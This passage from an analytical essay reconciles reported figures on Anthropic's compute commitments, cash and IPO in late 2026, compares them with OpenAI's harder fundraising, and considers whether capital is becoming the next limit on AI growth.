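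| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute contracts, plus Google's possible later capacity | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven large service contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | Compute and infrastructure commitments, in the 2 November filing | Sean |
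| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the 10 November filing | EconoTimes |

The $900.9 billion figure is the best to use because it is the most recent and covers the most. Google's later capacity would bring the total to slightly more than $1 trillion. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in those seven contracts. That percentage may be wrong for the full amount because it covers only those contracts.

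The cash figures are easier to reconcile. The $122 billion that Tully gives appears to be the balance at the end of June. By the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in total. Sean compares the year's bills with $146.7 billion, which also includes $14.8 billion that Anthropic could borrow from banks but hadn't yet. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half, which is more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes gives for all computing. Kahn's figure probably includes researchers' pay.

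The reported size of the November share sale also depends on the date. Anthropic first sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising the $81.3 billion reported in Ruwitch's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders received just under $2 billion of that total. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and the memory maker Micron.

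### Why $250 billion isn't enough

After the sale, Anthropic had about $250 billion, before subtracting fees and spending after September. That is three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. Customers have therefore paid for nearly everything it has done so far.

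But $451.6 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and its costs other than compute were $20 billion a year, it would have about $203 billion to spend on compute over four and a quarter years. Together with the $250 billion it already holds, that would just cover the payments due through 2030, leaving almost nothing for the remaining $449 billion.

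Anthropic could probably survive for several years without new investors, but it couldn't keep growing as before. Its commitments from late 2027 to 2030 average about $117 billion a year, three times its present spending. If spending grew fourfold a year, it would pass that level within a year. At the spending rate projected for autumn 2028, $250 billion would last less than five months. To keep growing at that pace, Anthropic would need much higher revenue, new investors, or suppliers willing to pay for the chips upfront.

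Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's cash reserve makes this gap less dangerous, which may be one reason suppliers are willing to sign such long contracts with the company.

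Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he plans compute around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth, so he expects revenue to beat it about nine times out of ten. If growth is strong, Anthropic has too little compute and has to buy more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter for $5 billion. The shortage is partly financial, even though it looks from outside like a shortage of chips, because Anthropic might have ordered more chips earlier if it had been less worried about paying for them.

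### OpenAI's difficult autumn

OpenAI raised money easily in the spring, when its round reached $122 billion in March. After delaying its stock market listing, it tried to raise another $30 billion, according to Rao's *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (2026). It got $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it first wanted, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion and was still looking for the other $9 billion. Even the full $20 billion would cover less than five months of its 2026 compute budget.

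Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites reports that OpenAI had more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments and revenue of $50 billion a year. The commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue, the same ratio as Anthropic's. The two companies' totals may count different things, but the size of OpenAI's commitments probably doesn't explain why investors were less interested. Slower growth might explain it, since OpenAI's revenue rate rose 77% in a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year before.

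The disappointing round is weaker evidence of a general shortage of funding than it first appears. OpenAI might have raised more at a lower price, and many of its likely investors had already bought shares in March. Some may also have been saving money for Anthropic's IPO. But OpenAI is one of the two or three labs most likely to build AGI first, so even a shortage that affects only OpenAI could slow the field.

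### Is capital the next shortage?

By the autumn, some financial journalists thought money was becoming a limit on AI. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026), in Semafor, described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), in Fortune, argued that the sector was reaching the limits of what Wall Street would provide. The largest cloud companies expected to invest about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Several companies needed outside money at about the same time. Meta planned to sell $95 billion of shares, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion and Oracle wanted $20 billion. Together with Anthropic's sale, these come to about $300 billion.

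Lenders may also have to stop funding AI while they still have confidence in it, because banks limit how much they lend to any one industry. A senior lender at a large European bank said the bank was approaching its limit for technology. The credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta to negative because of the company's negative cash flow and uncertain investment plans. In a filing, Meta recommended raising money soon, "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market".

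Revenue may not grow fast enough to reassure lenders. Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. The $8.5 trillion works out to about $2 trillion a year, or 17 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning. Forecasts of AI revenue are very uncertain because one company's sales can grow 14-fold in a year, but closing the gap would take extraordinary growth across the whole industry.

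Share prices also fell, with the PHLX index of chip makers losing a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A company whose share price has fallen by a quarter must sell a third more shares to raise the same sum. A lower share price can also make a supplier less willing to guarantee a customer's debts.

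In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, concentrates losses. If Anthropic got into trouble, Broadcom would lose orders and its Anthropic shares would fall in value, just when it might have to pay up to $29 billion under its guarantee. Outsiders would also struggle to see the problem coming, because details of the debt behind the chip lease are spread across four other companies' filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

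The main evidence against a general shortage is Anthropic's IPO, which took place during the sell-off. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set the price, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and gave the banks an option on another 123.75 million. Anthropic sold more shares at a higher price and raised 26% more than the maximum possible on those terms, including the option. Suppliers bought only 22% of the combined total, whereas Amazon and Nvidia supplied 73% of the money in OpenAI's February announcement.

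Bank of America's analysts thought capital was still ample for companies with strong credit ratings and for projects backed by a supplier. Executives of smaller cloud companies said much the same in the sponsored article on The Information, although its title calls capital the real bottleneck. An executive at the cloud company Nebius said it could borrow based on Meta's credit, because Meta had promised to take any chips that Nebius couldn't rent to others. The chief financial officer of Lambda, another cloud company, thought coordinating construction with demand could be a bigger problem than capital.

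In late 2026, money was getting more expensive and investors more selective, but the best-placed borrowers could still raise plenty. This fits a shortage that limits OpenAI and smaller cloud companies before it limits the whole field. The warnings should still worry people who expect fast growth to continue. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who is well placed to judge how much risk his company can take, said that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI.

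### What would go first

If new funding stopped, labs without revenue would have trouble raising their next round, though many have enough cash for a year or two. A large lab would first cut whatever it can cancel cheaply. For Anthropic, that includes the short-term contracts that made up about half its compute bill in the third quarter. It can also end its original Colossus lease, which costs $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Later in the year it signed further deals with SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, and those may have different terms.

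Anthropic would next cut capacity that has not been delivered yet. It can cancel parts of its Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to supply them, and it could decline the later capacity Google may offer. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon for chips would be much harder to avoid. Since it has to pay for those chips anyway, it would keep using them or try to rent them out.

If funding stopped, the effect on research would depend on why. If investors withdrew while customers still wanted more, a lab would move chips from experiments to serving customers, because customers bring in cash. If customers were leaving, some of the chips that served them would become free and researchers might briefly have more compute than before, but the lab would run out of money sooner than in the first case.

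Cloud companies would react more slowly because most have large profits from other businesses. They would probably finish data centres that were nearly complete, postpone sites where construction hadn't begun, and order fewer chips. Smaller cloud companies that depend on loans would have to cut first. Within a few months, chip makers would see orders fall and delay new factories. Those delays would reduce chip supply only years later, so a short funding crisis in 2027 could cause a shortage around 2030 even if investors had returned by then.

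The chips already running would still exist. If Anthropic defaulted on its lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and a rival might buy them cheaply. A lab that still had $250 billion could gain from a crisis that ruined others. The field would lose future growth in compute more than existing capacity. Under the model described earlier, halving that growth would delay AI's ability to complete month-long software tasks by nearly two years or more.

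### Signs to watch in 2027

The next chip leases should give an early indication of whether investors can keep paying. Lenders without a guarantee accepted 8.5% from Anthropic. If they take a larger share of later deals at a similar rate, Epoch AI's conclusion will look stronger. If they demand 12%, or lend only when a supplier guarantees everything, the system will depend on how much risk a few companies can carry. AI XPV's lenders plan to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. If they fall behind, the cause will matter, because a delay due to late chips would not mean that lenders had become nervous.

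OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which will test whether investors were avoiding the company or only its price. If it raises $50 billion or more at a valuation near $1 trillion, investors were willing to fund it all along at a lower price. If it can't raise that much even after a large cut to its valuation, and new compute contracts shrink across the industry, a lack of capital will have begun to limit at least one leading lab.

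Falling chip rents would be the sign that hardware no longer limits the field as a whole, especially if cloud companies cut their investment plans and finished data centres stood partly empty. The cause could be either a shortage of money or weak demand. Investors can distinguish the two by looking at how much labs earn for each dollar of compute. A lab that earns well over $1.78 and still can't borrow is short of capital, whereas a lab that earns less may have built too much.
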